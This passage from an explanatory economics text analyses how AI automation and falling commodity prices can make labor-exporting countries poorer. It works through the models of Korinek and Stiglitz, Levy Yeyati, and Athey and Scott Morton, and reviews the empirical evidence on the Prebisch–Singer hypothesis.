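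Workers in rich countries take the same 5.1% pay cut. Their countries can still gain because they also own capital, and the return on capital rises by 16.5%. What happens to a country's income therefore depends on how much capital it has for each of its workers, compared with a world average of 2:

| Capital per worker in the country | Change in national income |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5.1% |
| 0.5 | −2.0% |
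| 1 | +0.3% |
| 2 (world average) | +3.5% |
| 4 | +7.2% |

The break-even point is about 0.9, a little under half of the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz think that some countries, such as China, have changed enough to be among the winners from AI. At the other extreme, they describe a country that exports textiles to pay for imported food, where a lower export price could push people already close to subsistence below it. The same algebra applies to oil exporters when a technology saves oil.

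In Samuelson's example, the losing country's income cannot fall below its autarky level. In this model that level is zero, because a country without capital produces no consumption goods on its own, so its whole income is a gain from trade. Actual labor exporters grow some of their own food and own some buildings and machines, so the model overstates how much they could lose.

### Why the thresholds cannot be read off data

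The value of *K*/*L* depends on the units used for capital. Halving the size of the unit doubles the ratio without any real change in the economy. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the threshold of 1 holds only for the units in which they wrote the formula. A figure for the world's capital per worker therefore cannot show whether the world is in the range where labor loses, and a country's own figure cannot show whether the country is above the break-even point.

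The condition can be stated in terms of costs, because *K*/*L* in the model equals the cost of having a worker do a newly automated task divided by the cost of having a machine do it. In the worked example, machines take over 5% of all tasks at half the cost, so output rises by about 5% × ln 2, or 3.5%. If workers receive 60% of output, the upper limit on *K*/*L* is 5.3, so wages fall unless automation cuts the cost of these tasks by about four fifths or more.

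Automation that is only slightly cheaper than workers is therefore the worst kind for them. If *K*/*L* is barely above 1, the same innovation lowers the wage by more than 8% and adds almost nothing to output. If *K*/*L* is 10, output rises by 12.2% and the wage rises by 2.9%, even though workers' share still falls from 60% to 55%. *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021) calls progress capital-biased if it lowers labor's share of income, and labor-saving only if it lowers wages outright. A falling labor share does not by itself show that labor exporters are losing.

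The model treats all raw labor as the same, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that call center workers would be better off if chatbots were very cheap. In the model, a call center agent who loses a job moves straight to another task at the going wage. In practice, a country that specializes in the work being automated would lose more than the model implies, at least until its workers found something else to export. To estimate these losses, economists need a calibrated model, such as the one by Alonso and co-authors that Korinek and Stiglitz cite.

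### What happens when capital catches up

So far the amount of capital has been fixed. But the innovation raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and the additional capital raises wages. Korinek and Stiglitz use a standard model of saving in which the long-run return on capital depends on people's impatience, the rate at which capital wears out and the growth rate of consumption. If the innovation changes none of these, investment continues until the return falls back to its original level.

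In a model with only capital and labor, workers must then be better off. The new technique lowers the cost of output at the old wage and return on capital, so once the return is back at its old level, the whole saving goes to wages.

In the worked example, the wage returns to its original level once the world's capital stock has grown by 12%. Once the stock has grown by 32%, the return on capital is back to normal and the wage is 7.5% higher than before the innovation. An exporter that owns no capital still shares in this gain, because its wage rises no matter who owns the machines.

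If automation made the world's capital grow one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would, wages would take about 12 years to recover and about 28 years to reach their new level. Another labor-saving innovation could push them down again in the meantime. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe cases in which the long-run return on capital rises, which can leave workers permanently worse off.

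Their main answer to the long-run argument, however, is that some things cannot be accumulated. Suppose production also needs land or natural resources, *N*, which receive a fixed share *c* of output:

$$Y = A K^{a} N^{c} L^{1-a-c}$$

Automation again raises *a* at the expense of labor's share, and capital again grows until its return is back to normal. Labor and land together must gain, but land may take more than the whole gain. As output grows, land becomes scarcer and landowners can charge more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz's Proposition 5 shows that workers lose even in the long run if there is too little land per worker. Since long-run capital per worker depends on the amount of land, their condition can also be written in terms of capital per worker before the innovation:

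$$1 < \frac{K}{L} < e^{c/(1-a-c)}$$

Without land, *c* is zero and the upper limit is 1, so no innovation that firms would adopt can hurt workers in the long run. The next table repeats the worked example (*K*/*L* is 2 and *a* rises from 0.40 to 0.45) with different land shares.

| Land's share of output | Labor's share, before and after | Wage at first | Wage in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 55% | −5.1% | +7.5% |
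| 10% | 50%, 45% | −6.8% | +5.6% |
| 20% | 40%, 35% | −9.4% | +2.6% |
| 30% | 30%, 25% | −13.7% | −2.3% |

In the last row, output and land rents both end up 17% higher while the wage is 2.3% lower. But this result requires a land share as large as labor's. With a land share of 10%, workers lose in the long run only if *K*/*L* is below about 1.2, which means machines save less than a fifth of the cost of the tasks they take over. Proposition 5 therefore proves that a permanent loss is possible but doesn't show that one is likely. Its condition becomes easier to satisfy as automation goes further. If labor's share fell to 10% and land's share stayed at 10%, the upper limit on *K*/*L* would rise from 1.2 to 2.7. If machines could replace workers in every task, landowners would receive the whole long-run gain.

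Korinek and Stiglitz point out that skilled workers, like landowners, could take more than the whole gain and leave unskilled workers worse off, although people can respond by training. They also expect AI to produce firms with a lot of market power, because a program costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy. A firm that keeps its prices high passes on less of the productivity gain, so labor exporters would get less of the benefit that is supposed to make up for their lost work.

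### How this differs from Bhagwati's case

Bhagwati held foreigners' willingness to trade fixed and let the exporting country grow. Korinek and Stiglitz instead hold the exporter's workers and techniques fixed, and its income falls because foreign producers need less of what it sells. In the terms used here, this is a loss from growth abroad.

Immiserizing growth cannot happen in their model. A country that makes no importables can lose from its own growth only if foreign demand for its exports is inelastic. When *a* is 0.4, a 1% fall in the wage raises the world's demand for raw labor by 2.5%. Even if poor countries supplied all the raw labor and their workers became 10% more productive, the price of each unit they exported would fall by only 3.7% and their income would rise by 5.9%.

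Elastic demand also rules out the export tax that works in Bhagwati's case. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, exporters would lose more from the fall in sales than they would gain from the higher price, and workers kept out of the export industry would have nothing else to produce. The country's best option on its own is to keep exporting at the lower price.

The two cases can look the same in national accounts. Suppose productivity in a small labor exporter rises by 3% while the innovation abroad lowers its export price by 5.1%. Its real GDP grows by 3% and its real income falls by about 2.3%, as they would under immiserizing growth. But without the productivity growth, its income would have fallen by 5.1%.

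## Models in which the exporting country adopts AI and loses

A country's own use of AI can also make it poorer, even if its export prices do not change. In Levy Yeyati's model of firms that replace local workers with foreign AI agents, the outcome depends largely on which industry adopts the agents and how much of the saving the agents' suppliers keep.

### How a country pays for foreign AI agents

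The model has three industries. Tradables are goods and services that the country can sell abroad at a fixed world price. Local services, such as bookkeeping for domestic firms, have only domestic customers. Firms in both industries can use AI agents. The third industry is work that only people do, such as care. Workers move freely between the three, and wages cannot fall below the wage floor.

A firm switches to agents as soon as they cost less than workers. The price it pays depends on the supplier's bargaining share *z*, which is the part of the saving that the supplier keeps:

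$$\text{price} = z \times \text{cost of a worker} + (1-z) \times \text{supplier's cost}$$

If a task costs $10 with a worker and costs the supplier $2, the saving is $8. If *z* is 0.5, the firm pays the supplier $6 and each keeps $4 of the saving.

Levy Yeyati assumes balanced trade, so the country must pay for imported AI agents in tradables. The figures come from Brazil's and Mexico's accounts for 2014, before generative AI. Brazilian households spend 36.4% of their budget on tradables and 35.4% on local services. In local services, 49.4% of revenue pays for the tasks that workers do, and the rest goes to owners of assets in fixed supply, such as buildings.

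Suppose wages are at the floor and agents take over 1% of the tasks in Brazil's local services. Foreign suppliers then receive 0.175% of national income (1% × 0.494 × 0.354). Costs in the tradable industry have not changed, so it produces as much as before, but some of that output must now go abroad to pay the suppliers. Residents therefore have to consume fewer tradables. Their consumption falls because the displaced workers have lost their pay and spend less on everything, and other people lose their jobs as a result. Since residents spend 36.4% of their income on tradables, income has to fall by 0.175 / 0.364 = 0.48%. This loss is the same however cheap the agents are, because firms in this model spend a fixed amount on each task and get more work for it when agents are cheaper.

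In tradables, the result can be the opposite. If agents cost half as much as workers, replacing 1% of the tasks lowers the industry's cost of completing its tasks by 0.69%. Firms respond by producing 0.97% more, which they can sell abroad at the same price. Suppliers take 0.58% of the industry's revenue, so the country keeps 0.39% more, and national income rises by the same percentage. The extra export revenue can therefore cover the payments to suppliers, whereas adoption in local services adds to the import bill without adding to exports.

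### The supplier's share at which adoption hurts

Income falls, but agents also make local services cheaper, so Levy Yeyati looks at value added at constant prices. This is the country's output minus the agents it imports, both valued at the prices before the change. As long as the price of agents stays the same, a small change in this measure equals the change in what residents consume.

When income falls by 1%, consumption falls by less, because local prices fall as well. The percentage is

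$$B = \gamma_T + (1-\alpha_N)\gamma_N + (1-\alpha_R)\gamma_R$$

*γ* is an industry's share of household spending, and *α* is the share of its revenue that goes to inputs in fixed supply. *T* is tradables, *N* is local services and *R* is work that only people do. For Brazil, *B* is 0.364 + 0.494 × 0.354 + 0.576 × 0.283 = 0.702.

In the local-services example, the 0.48% fall in income therefore lowers consumption by 0.34%. Cheaper services raise consumption by 0.175% times the natural logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the agent's price. If agents cost half as much as workers, that gain is 0.12%, and residents' consumption falls by 0.22% overall. The gain equals the loss when the logarithm is *B*/*γ<sub>T</sub>*, or 0.702 / 0.364 = 1.93, which means an agent costs 14.5% as much as a worker.

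For tradables, replacing 1% of the tasks raises output by (1 − *α<sub>T</sub>*)/*α<sub>T</sub>* percent times the same logarithm, and suppliers take 1 − *α<sub>T</sub>* percent of revenue. The country gains if the logarithm is above *α<sub>T</sub>*. For Brazil, *α<sub>T</sub>* is 0.417, so the agent has to cost less than 65.9% of what a worker costs.

The same two percentages are the thresholds for the supplier's bargaining share. Even if an agent costs its supplier almost nothing, the buyer pays at least *z* times the cost of a worker. If *z* is above 0.145, no agent can be cheap enough for its use in Brazil's local services to raise value added. The thresholds are

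$$z_T = e^{-\alpha_T}, \qquad z_N = e^{-B/\gamma_T}$$

| | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on tradables, local services, human-only work | 0.364, 0.354, 0.283 | 0.326, 0.419, 0.254 |
| Share of revenue going to fixed factors in the same industries | 0.417, 0.506, 0.424 | 0.795, 0.675, 0.573 |
| *B* | 0.702 | 0.571 |
| Threshold in tradables | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Threshold in local services | 0.15 | 0.17 |

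If the supplier kept 30% of the saving, adopting agents in local services would therefore harm both countries, while adopting them in tradables could still help if agents were cheap enough. Below a threshold, the outcome depends on the agent's price. A Brazilian bookkeeping firm gains by switching to an agent that costs 90% of an employee's wage, but the country gains only when the agent costs less than about 15% of that wage.

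Low wages make these conditions harder to meet. If an agent does an hour's work for $2 in every country, it costs 10% as much as a worker who earns $20 an hour and 67% as much as one who earns $3. Under Brazil's thresholds, a country with the $20 wage would gain from agents in both industries, and a country with the $3 wage would gain in neither.

The thresholds apply to the first tasks that agents take over, and they move closer together as adoption spreads. Once agents do half the tasks in both industries, Brazil's thresholds are 0.56 for tradables and 0.21 for local services.

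The Mexican figure for tradables is much less certain than the others. It rests on the assumption that all non-labor income goes to inputs that cannot expand, which makes Mexican exporters slow to grow when their costs fall. Levy Yeyati's alternative estimates, based on how US manufacturers respond to prices, would put the threshold between 0.68 and 0.79. The local-services thresholds do not depend on this response. They stay between 0.14 and 0.30 in both countries when Levy Yeyati changes the year, the industry classification and the measure of labor income.

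### Income can fall while consumption rises

For larger changes, Levy Yeyati asks how much tradable output has to grow to keep national income from falling, and how much it has to grow to keep consumption from falling. If agents do a share *m<sub>T</sub>* of the tasks in tradables and *m<sub>N</sub>* of those in local services, income holds up only if tradable output is at least this many times what it was:

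$$\frac{1 + (\gamma_N/\gamma_T)(1-\alpha_N)\,m_N}{1-(1-\alpha_T)\,m_T}$$

The numerator is the extra demand for imports that comes from local services. The denominator is the share of tradable revenue that stays in the country after exporters have paid their own suppliers. The hurdle for consumption is lower because local services have become cheaper. Suppose agents take over half the tasks in both industries at half the cost of workers, with wages at the floor:

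| | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in tradable output needed to maintain income | 75% | 35% |
| Growth needed to maintain consumption | 61% | 24% |
| Growth that lower costs produce | 62% | 9% |
| Change in national income | −7% | −19% |
| Change in consumption | +1% | −7% |
| Change in paid hours | −26% | −42% |

Brazil would earn less but consume slightly more in total. The share of consumption going to the people who used to work the lost hours depends on taxes and benefits, and the government would have to pay for those benefits out of a smaller national income.

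Cheaper agents would help both countries. If agents cost a quarter as much as workers, Mexico's consumption would rise by about 3%, although its income would still fall by 11%. Brazil's exporters would expand enough to employ everyone and push wages above the floor, and national income would rise by more than a quarter. In this model, a country always gains when agents become cheaper for tasks they already do. In local services, this raises consumption without changing income or paid hours. Losses come from extending agents to new tasks while the saving is small.

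### Lower export prices

The models so far assume that exporters can sell any amount at the same price. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, doubt that this would hold if firms worldwide adopted AI at once, and they expect some traded services, such as outsourced call centers, to shrink. Levy Yeyati calculates the effects of a fall in an export price but does not explain why it might happen. At the wage floor, each 1% fall lowers national income by 1/*α<sub>T</sub>* percent, which is 2.4% in Brazil and 1.3% in Mexico. Consumption falls by about 1.3% in Brazil and 0.4% in Mexico.

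In the example with half the tasks at half the cost, a 5% lower export price would turn Brazil's small gain in consumption into a loss of about 6%, and its income would be 18% lower instead of 7% lower. Brazil is more exposed than Mexico, and gains more from cheap agents, because its exporters adjust their output more.

These effects are much larger than the real-income rule would give, because most of the loss comes from exporters laying off workers whose pay cannot fall. If wages were flexible and no agents were in use, a lower export price would leave consumption unchanged, since the country in this model buys and sells the same tradable good. A 25% price fall, one of Levy Yeyati's stress scenarios, would halve Brazil's income with wages at the floor. People would be unlikely to keep refusing lower pay, measured in foreign currency, if incomes fell that far, especially as local prices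 would be falling too.

### Losing the skills to go back

Firms can also become more dependent on their suppliers over time. Levy Yeyati assumes that a country's skills in a line of work depend on how many hours people spend doing it. If AI agents take over the work, skills decline, and it costs more to have people do it again.

In the earlier example, a worker does the task for $10, the supplier's cost is $2 and the firm pays $6. Suppose workers become 20% less productive, raising the cost of using a worker to $12.50. When the contract comes up for renewal, the same bargaining rule gives a price of $7.25. The supplier's costs have not changed, but its price is 21% higher because the firm's alternative costs more.

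Each firm may foresee this and still adopt, because its own choice barely affects the workforce's skills. The damage may also be hard to see in trade statistics. Since firms spend a fixed amount on each task, when the price of local services rises, the country's bill for imported agents stays the same but firms get less work for the money.

The effect disappears if the firm can switch cheaply to another supplier, because the rival's price then limits what the current supplier can charge. The effect also occurs only if adoption reduces the hours people work in that industry. If an export industry expands fast enough, as many people as before can keep their skills in use.

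### How much a foreign supplier can charge

Levy Yeyati takes the supplier's share of the saving as given. Athey and Scott Morton instead let a single foreign supplier choose its prices, and it can charge firms both for each use and for access. Their main model assumes full employment, so workers who lose their jobs move into another industry and lower its wages. The country exports nothing from either industry, so exports cannot help pay for the AI.

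Their formula for welfare with AI, relative to welfare without it, is

$$\left(\frac{\text{old unit cost}}{\text{new unit cost}}\right)^{a} \times \left(\frac{F}{F+\varphi}\right)^{a/(\sigma-1)} \times \frac{\text{new income}}{\text{old income}}$$

Here *a* is the share of spending on the industry that uses AI, *F* is a firm's other fixed cost, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between firms. The middle term appears because the access fee drives some firms out of business, leaving customers with less choice.

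Athey and Scott Morton find that the supplier typically charges as much as it can without making firms go back to the old technique. Suppose *σ* is 4 and the access fee is half of *F*. Firms will then pay for AI only if it cuts their unit cost by at least 12.6%, measured at the wages that prevail after all firms have adopted it. If the supplier charges up to this limit, consumers gain from the lower cost but lose as much from having a third fewer firms to choose from. This gain and loss cancel for any fee and any *σ*, so consumers are no better off than they would be with the old technique at the new wages.

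Athey and Scott Morton also describe a "double harm" to displaced workers, who lose when AI arrives and can lose again when its price rises. Adoption in this model is all or nothing, so as long as firms keep using AI, a higher fee brings back none of the lost jobs. It only raises prices and sends more income abroad. If a regulator caps one of the fees, the supplier raises the other.

### What these losses rest on

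Without the wage floor, Levy Yeyati's result for value added changes sign. With full employment, fixed skills and fixed foreign prices, adoption that cuts costs raises output. In the Brazilian local-services example, replacing 1% of tasks at half the cost would raise value added by 0.12% with full employment, but lower it by 0.22% at the wage floor. The difference, 0.34% of value added, equals what the people who stopped working used to earn.

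Whether Brazil loses therefore depends partly on why the wage floor exists. If people refuse lower pay because their time at home is worth as much to them, those who stop working at the floor lose little, and counting the value of that time would turn Brazil's loss back into a gain. Levy Yeyati leaves this value out, measuring only income and market consumption. If the floor comes from a minimum wage, or from benefits that other people's taxes pay for, the lost output is a real loss to the country. The result also depends on how far current wages are above the floor. In some of Levy Yeyati's simulations that start wages a quarter or a half above it, consumption does not fall, whatever the supplier's share.

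*Minimum Wage Rates and the Pure Theory of International Trade* (Brecher, 1974) analyzes the minimum-wage economy that Levy Yeyati uses as a benchmark. *Labor‐eliminating technical change in a developing economy* (Gilbert and Oladi, 2021) applies a similar idea to automation. Gilbert and Oladi assume that factory wages are too high for everyone who wants a factory job to get one, which gives factories an extra reason to automate. For example, suppose a factory worker earns $10 and could produce $6 worth of food on a farm, while a machine does the same factory work for $8. The factory saves $2 by buying the machine. If the worker goes back to the farm, the country has spent $8 to free labor worth $6, so it is $2 poorer. If the worker stays in the city without a job, it is $8 poorer. Gilbert and Oladi conclude that automation can lower output and raise unemployment, and that the wage distortion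 makes immiserizing growth possible. This is an instance of Bhagwati's general theory of distortions.

In many poorer countries, few people can afford to refuse low pay. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which half of all workers have informal jobs, without contracts or social insurance. Only formal firms, which produce tradables, use imported AI. Anyone who loses a formal job can move to informal work. When the world price of AI falls by 1%, formal employment shrinks if AI easily replaces workers and grows if the two work better together. Real wages rise in both cases, because the country produces more tradables and people spend part of the extra income on informal services.

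This is a more favorable result than Levy Yeyati's, but the model leaves out the most harmful kind of adoption, since local services use no AI. External debt also falls in both cases, though the equations for it are inconsistent. In the household budget, the debt variable is bonds the country owns, but in the balance of payments it is money the country owes. Montes-Rojas and colleagues add that if firms adopt AI because managers favor it, rather than because it has become cheaper, formal employment falls sharply and the trade balance worsens. *Labor‐Eliminating Technological Progress and Foreign Direct Investment* (2026) concludes that in a developing economy whose factories automate, an inflow of foreign capital raises wages, and restricting it does not help workers.

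Levy Yeyati's results also depend on how much work agents take over, which nobody has measured for a whole economy. The simulations assume a quarter, a half or three quarters of the tasks in each industry. They also assume the supplier's share of the saving. Levy Yeyati notes that the list price of a given level of AI performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) between November 2022 and October 2024. This suggests that suppliers do not keep all of the saving, but it does not show what a firm pays for a finished piece of work, including the cost of checking it. Data on service exports since generative AI arrived can show whether exporters are losing orders, but not how much of the saving their suppliers keep.

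Full employment does not guarantee a gain either, if automation changes which skills people acquire. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies an economy in which people learn senior work by doing junior work first. Suppose a junior worker produces and earns $40, a senior worker produces and earns $60, and a machine then does the junior's work for $39. Junior pay falls to $39 and senior pay rises to about $61. Total pay over a career is the same, but more of it comes late, and people value later money less, so some choose jobs that require no experience. The economy ends up with fewer senior workers and lower output, even though every market works perfectly.

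Much cheaper machines raise output and welfare in this model, so the risk again comes from automation that is barely worth adopting. Preventing the loss would also hurt some workers, because those who are already senior when the machines arrive get the higher pay without having gone through the period of lower pay. Asriyan and colleagues assume a closed economy that makes its own machines. A country that had to import them would also need exports to pay for them.

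## What two centuries of commodity prices show

According to the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis, raw materials become cheaper relative to manufactured goods over the long run. If it is true, countries that sell raw materials and buy manufactures face ever worse terms of trade, even while the world economy grows. Economists have tested it on price records that go back much further than those for garments or call centers.

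### What Prebisch and Singer claimed

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist, and Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, published the idea almost simultaneously in May 1950. Prebisch presented it in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its Principal Problems*, a report for the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America, and Singer in an article, *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*. According to *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003), the statistics came from Singer's work at the UN, but the two men arrived at their explanations separately.

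Prebisch used British statistics. Britain imported mostly food and raw materials and exported mostly manufactures, so he used its import prices to represent raw material prices and its export prices to represent manufactures prices. The ratio of raw material prices to manufactures prices, set at 100 for 1876–80, fell to 64 by 1936–38. Grilli and Yang (1988), in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade of Developing Countries*, calculate that Prebisch's figures imply a decline of 0.95% a year.

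One explanation was that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, and that industry's use of raw materials grows more slowly than its output. If world income grows by 3% a year and each 1% of growth raises demand for raw materials by 0.5%, demand grows by 1.5% a year at constant prices. If producers' capacity grows by 2% a year, and a 1% price cut raises purchases by 0.4% and lowers production by 0.4%, the price has to fall by about 0.6% a year to keep supply and demand equal.

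The other explanation was about wages. Classical economists such as David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill had expected raw materials to become more expensive, because land is scarce while factories keep getting more productive. Prebisch and Singer argued that factory workers in rich countries had received the productivity gains as higher pay, while competition had made producers in poor countries pass their gains on to buyers through lower prices.

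Suppose a coffee picker harvests 10 kilos a day, which sell for $1 a kilo, and earns $10. A factory worker in a rich country makes one tool a day, which sells for $100, and earns $100. Both then become twice as productive. Plenty of people will pick coffee for $10 a day, so competition halves the price of coffee and the picker still earns $10. The factory worker has a union, or other employers to go to, so their pay doubles to $200 and the tool still costs $100. A day's factory work now buys four times as much coffee as before, while a day's picking still buys a tenth of a tool.

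The coffee country's output has doubled, its terms of trade have halved, and its real income is unchanged apart from the cheaper coffee its own people drink. Under Singer's mechanism, foreigners therefore get the benefit of growth, but the mechanism does not by itself make the exporter poorer. The exporter becomes poorer only if the price falls by a larger factor than productivity rises, or if some pickers lose their work.

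Prebisch and Singer assumed that many small producers sell raw materials and a few large firms sell manufactures. Grilli and Yang doubt this part of the account because large firms may also innovate faster, and the extra output would push the prices of manufactures down.

### How large the decline has been

Grilli and Yang built an index of 24 commodities, excluding fuels, from 1900 to 1986 and divided it by the export prices of manufactures from industrial countries. The ratio fell by 0.59% a year, or about 40% in total. Using the domestic prices of American manufactures instead gave 0.57%, and including fuels gave 0.52%. The ratio fell, as Prebisch had claimed, but at little more than half the rate he gave.

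The trend also varied a lot between commodities. Metals and agricultural raw materials such as cotton and rubber fell by a little over 0.8% a year, and cereals by nearly 0.7%. Coffee, cocoa and tea, which only developing countries export, rose by 0.63% a year. Most developing countries import more cereals than they export, so cheaper grain helped them, and they also export manufactures. Grilli and Yang estimate that, after the Second World War, a 1% fall in relative commodity prices lowered the terms of trade of developing countries without oil exports by only 0.28%.

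Later studies used longer records or more commodities. *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices* (Cashin and McDermott, 2002) used an index of industrial raw materials that *The Economist* has published since the nineteenth century. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) collected prices for 25 commodities, 12 of them from the seventeenth century onwards, and their *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates* (2016) combined most of these prices into one index. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2013) covered 40 commodities. *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller, 2026) used UN customs records for nearly all traded goods and a trade database from *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025).

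| Study | Prices | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilli and Yang | 24 commodities, without fuels | 1900–1986 | Fall of 0.6% a year |
| Cashin and McDermott | Industrial raw materials | 1862–1999 | Fall of about 1% a year |
| Harvey and colleagues (2010) | 25 commodities, separately | From 1650 | 11 of 25 fall over all or part of the period |
| Harvey and colleagues (2016) | 23 commodities, combined | 1650–2014 | Falls in every period except the 1820s to the 1870s |
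| Jacks | 40 commodities | 1900–2015 | Modest rise since 1950 |
| Keller | Nearly all traded goods | 1962–2025 | Farm products keep pace with manufactures, mining products lag slightly, fuels rise far more |

The longer records mostly support a decline in relative commodity prices, but the evidence since the middle of the twentieth century mostly does not. Keller warns that the result depends heavily on the years a study covers. For example, Grilli and Yang found that the relative prices of metals fell by 1.7% a year until 1941 and then rose by 0.5% a year.

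The trend in commodity prices also depends on what they are compared with. According to Keller, mining prices rose by about 500% between 1962 and 2025, nearly as much as the prices of manufactures, while the prices of everything the world produces, including services, rose by 700%. Mining products therefore lost about a quarter of their value against world output, but very little against the manufactures that mining countries import.

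### Better machines and cheaper ships

Manufactured goods improve over time much more than raw materials do. If a tractor costs twice as much as it did 30 years ago but does twice the work, the price of tractor work has not changed. Statistics that divide the value of exports by the number of tractors still show the price doubling, so wheat that sells for the same price as before seems to have lost half its purchasing power.

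Kravis and Lipsey (1981), in *Prices and Terms of Trade for Developed-Country Exports of Manufactured Goods*, replaced these average values with actual prices and corrected some of them for quality. By their measure, the price of manufactures sold by rich countries to developing countries rose 75% over about two decades, compared with 140% in the usual UN figures, a gap of more than 1% a year. If the UN figures had been that far off throughout the twentieth century, the relative prices of raw materials would have risen. Lipsey (1994), in *Quality Change and other Influences on Measures of Export Prices*, adds that giving more weight to fast-growing exporters such as Japan also lowers estimates of the price of manufactures.

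Grilli and Yang accept that quality change exaggerates the decline, but they don't think it explains all of it. The largest correction came from American machinery, where technology changed fastest, and they see no reason to apply it to chemicals or textiles. A broader index by Kravis and Lipsey, covering all manufactured exports, rose by 127% between 1953 and 1977, while the UN index rose by 153%. The gap is about 0.45% a year, and most of it appeared after 1972, when exchange rates were unstable. A bias of that size over the whole century would account for about three quarters of the 0.59% annual decline. The true decline in relative prices was therefore probably smaller than the published estimates, and it may have been close to zero.

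Shipping costs affect the original British data because Britain recorded imports at their price on arrival, including freight, and exports at their price on departure. Suppose a load of wheat sells for $100 in Liverpool, of which $40 is freight. If steamships cut the freight to $15 and the Liverpool price falls to $80, the British import price is 20% lower, but the exporting country receives $65 instead of $60. British goods also arrive in that country more cheaply. Both countries can gain while British statistics show a loss for the wheat exporter.

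*Terms of trade during the first globalization* (2023) uses data for the whole world from 1800 to 1913 instead of viewing trade only from Britain. Among both rich and poor countries, the terms of trade rose for some and fell for others, mainly because import prices changed. According to the article, the terms of trade probably did not play a crucial part in holding poor countries back. Grilli and Yang used market quotations for commodities instead of British import values, so freight costs distort their estimate less. In Keller's modern data, world import prices rise more slowly than world export prices, which Keller attributes to cheaper transport.

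### A steady trend or a few sudden falls

A 40% decline over a century can come from a slow slide or from one collapse. The difference matters for forecasting because a slide is likely to continue, while a collapse may never happen again.

In *Prebisch-Singer Redux* (2002), Cuddington, Ludema and Jayasuriya conclude that the evidence points mostly to a single sharp drop in relative commodity prices in 1921, with no trend before or after it. In Grilli and Yang's annual figures, these prices fell by 40% between 1920 and 1921, as much as the estimated trend decline over the whole 86 years.

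Grilli and Yang had tested for a break in 1921 and reported none, but their own regression is less clear. It shows relative prices rising by 1.3% a year before 1921, dropping by more than a third, and then falling by about 0.3% a year. The change in slope is statistically significant by the standard they set. A single permanent drop does not fit neatly either, because relative prices had climbed back to their 1900 level by 1925, and the Depression then cut them by 36% by 1932.

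Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a price always returns to its trend after a shock, 80 or 90 years of data are enough to estimate the trend fairly well. But if each shock is permanent, a price can drift a long way by chance, and ordinary tests will often find a trend where there is none. Harvey and colleagues used tests that work in both cases, which is one reason to take their mixed result for single commodities seriously. Fourteen of their 25 price series showed no significant decline in any part of the record.

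Cashin and McDermott found no break. More important for policy, they called the trend "completely dominated by the variability of prices" and therefore of little practical relevance. Grilli and Yang's data contain many large swings. Relative commodity prices rose by 50% between 1972 and 1974 and fell by 25% in 1975, while a trend of 0.6% a year adds up to 6% in a decade. Over 137 years, however, a decline of 1% a year reduces a price by three quarters, so the trend is small only for a government that plans a few years ahead.

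Economists also disagree about whether the swings are getting worse. Cashin and McDermott found that price swings became larger in the early 1900s, and that large movements became more frequent after fixed exchange rates ended in the early 1970s. Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Jacks found little evidence of any trend in volatility since 1700. Jacks also found that prices were much more volatile when war or protectionism cut countries off from world markets.

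### What the trend costs an exporter

The next table applies the real-income rule over 50 years to a country whose exports are 30% of GDP. In the first two rows, the country exports only raw materials and imports only manufactures. The last row uses Grilli and Yang's estimate of how much commodity prices moved developing countries' terms of trade.

| Annual fall in the terms of trade | Fall over 50 years | Real income lost by year 50 |
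|---|---|---|
| 1% (Cashin and McDermott's trend) | 39% | 14% |
| 0.6% (Grilli and Yang's trend) | 26% | 9% |
| 0.17% (0.28 × 0.6%) | 8% | 2.5% |

These losses are relative to constant terms of trade, and modest growth outweighs them. If output per person grows by 2% a year, it is 2.7 times as high after 50 years. Real income per person is then 2.5 times as high with the 0.6% trend and 2.3 times as high with the 1% trend. The trends reduce the country's income by 0.18% and 0.3% a year, so the country gets richer if output per person grows faster than that.

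A sudden fall is much more dangerous. A 40% drop like that of 1921 would cost the same country about 12% of its real income at once, more than the 0.6% trend would in 60 years. Harvey and colleagues (2016) also found that periods of falling commodity prices support growth in importers such as the US and depress it in exporters such as Chile.

Small price differences can still add up if a country invests the extra revenue. In one of Keller's simulations, mining prices 40% higher would have turned Sub-Saharan Africa's net foreign debt, 43% of its GDP in 2025, into net foreign wealth. The simulation assumes that customers would have bought as much at the higher price and that the region would have put all the extra revenue into foreign assets, so the result is an upper limit on what higher prices could have done.

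Exporters also sold much more. Between 1955 and 1983, the relative prices of the non-fuel commodities that developing countries exported fell by 0.4% a year, but volumes grew by 3.2%, so what these exports could buy grew by 2.8% a year. Even between 1921 and 1938, when relative prices fell by 1.2% a year, the purchasing power of the world's commodity exports rose by 0.4% a year. In Keller's data, the volume of mining exports grew more than 27-fold between 1962 and 2025.

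Larger volumes do not prove the exporters gained, because a country may have had to use more land and workers to produce them. The better measure is what an hour of work in the export industry can buy, which economists call the single factoral terms of trade. Its growth rate is roughly productivity growth minus the rate at which the terms of trade fall. If output per hour rises by 2% a year and the terms of trade fall by 0.6%, an hour's work buys about 1.4% more each year. Grilli and Yang found no strong evidence on productivity in developing countries' farms and mines as a whole, so they left the question open. They thought immiserizing growth might have occurred in particular commodities or periods, but that economists had to prove it case by case.

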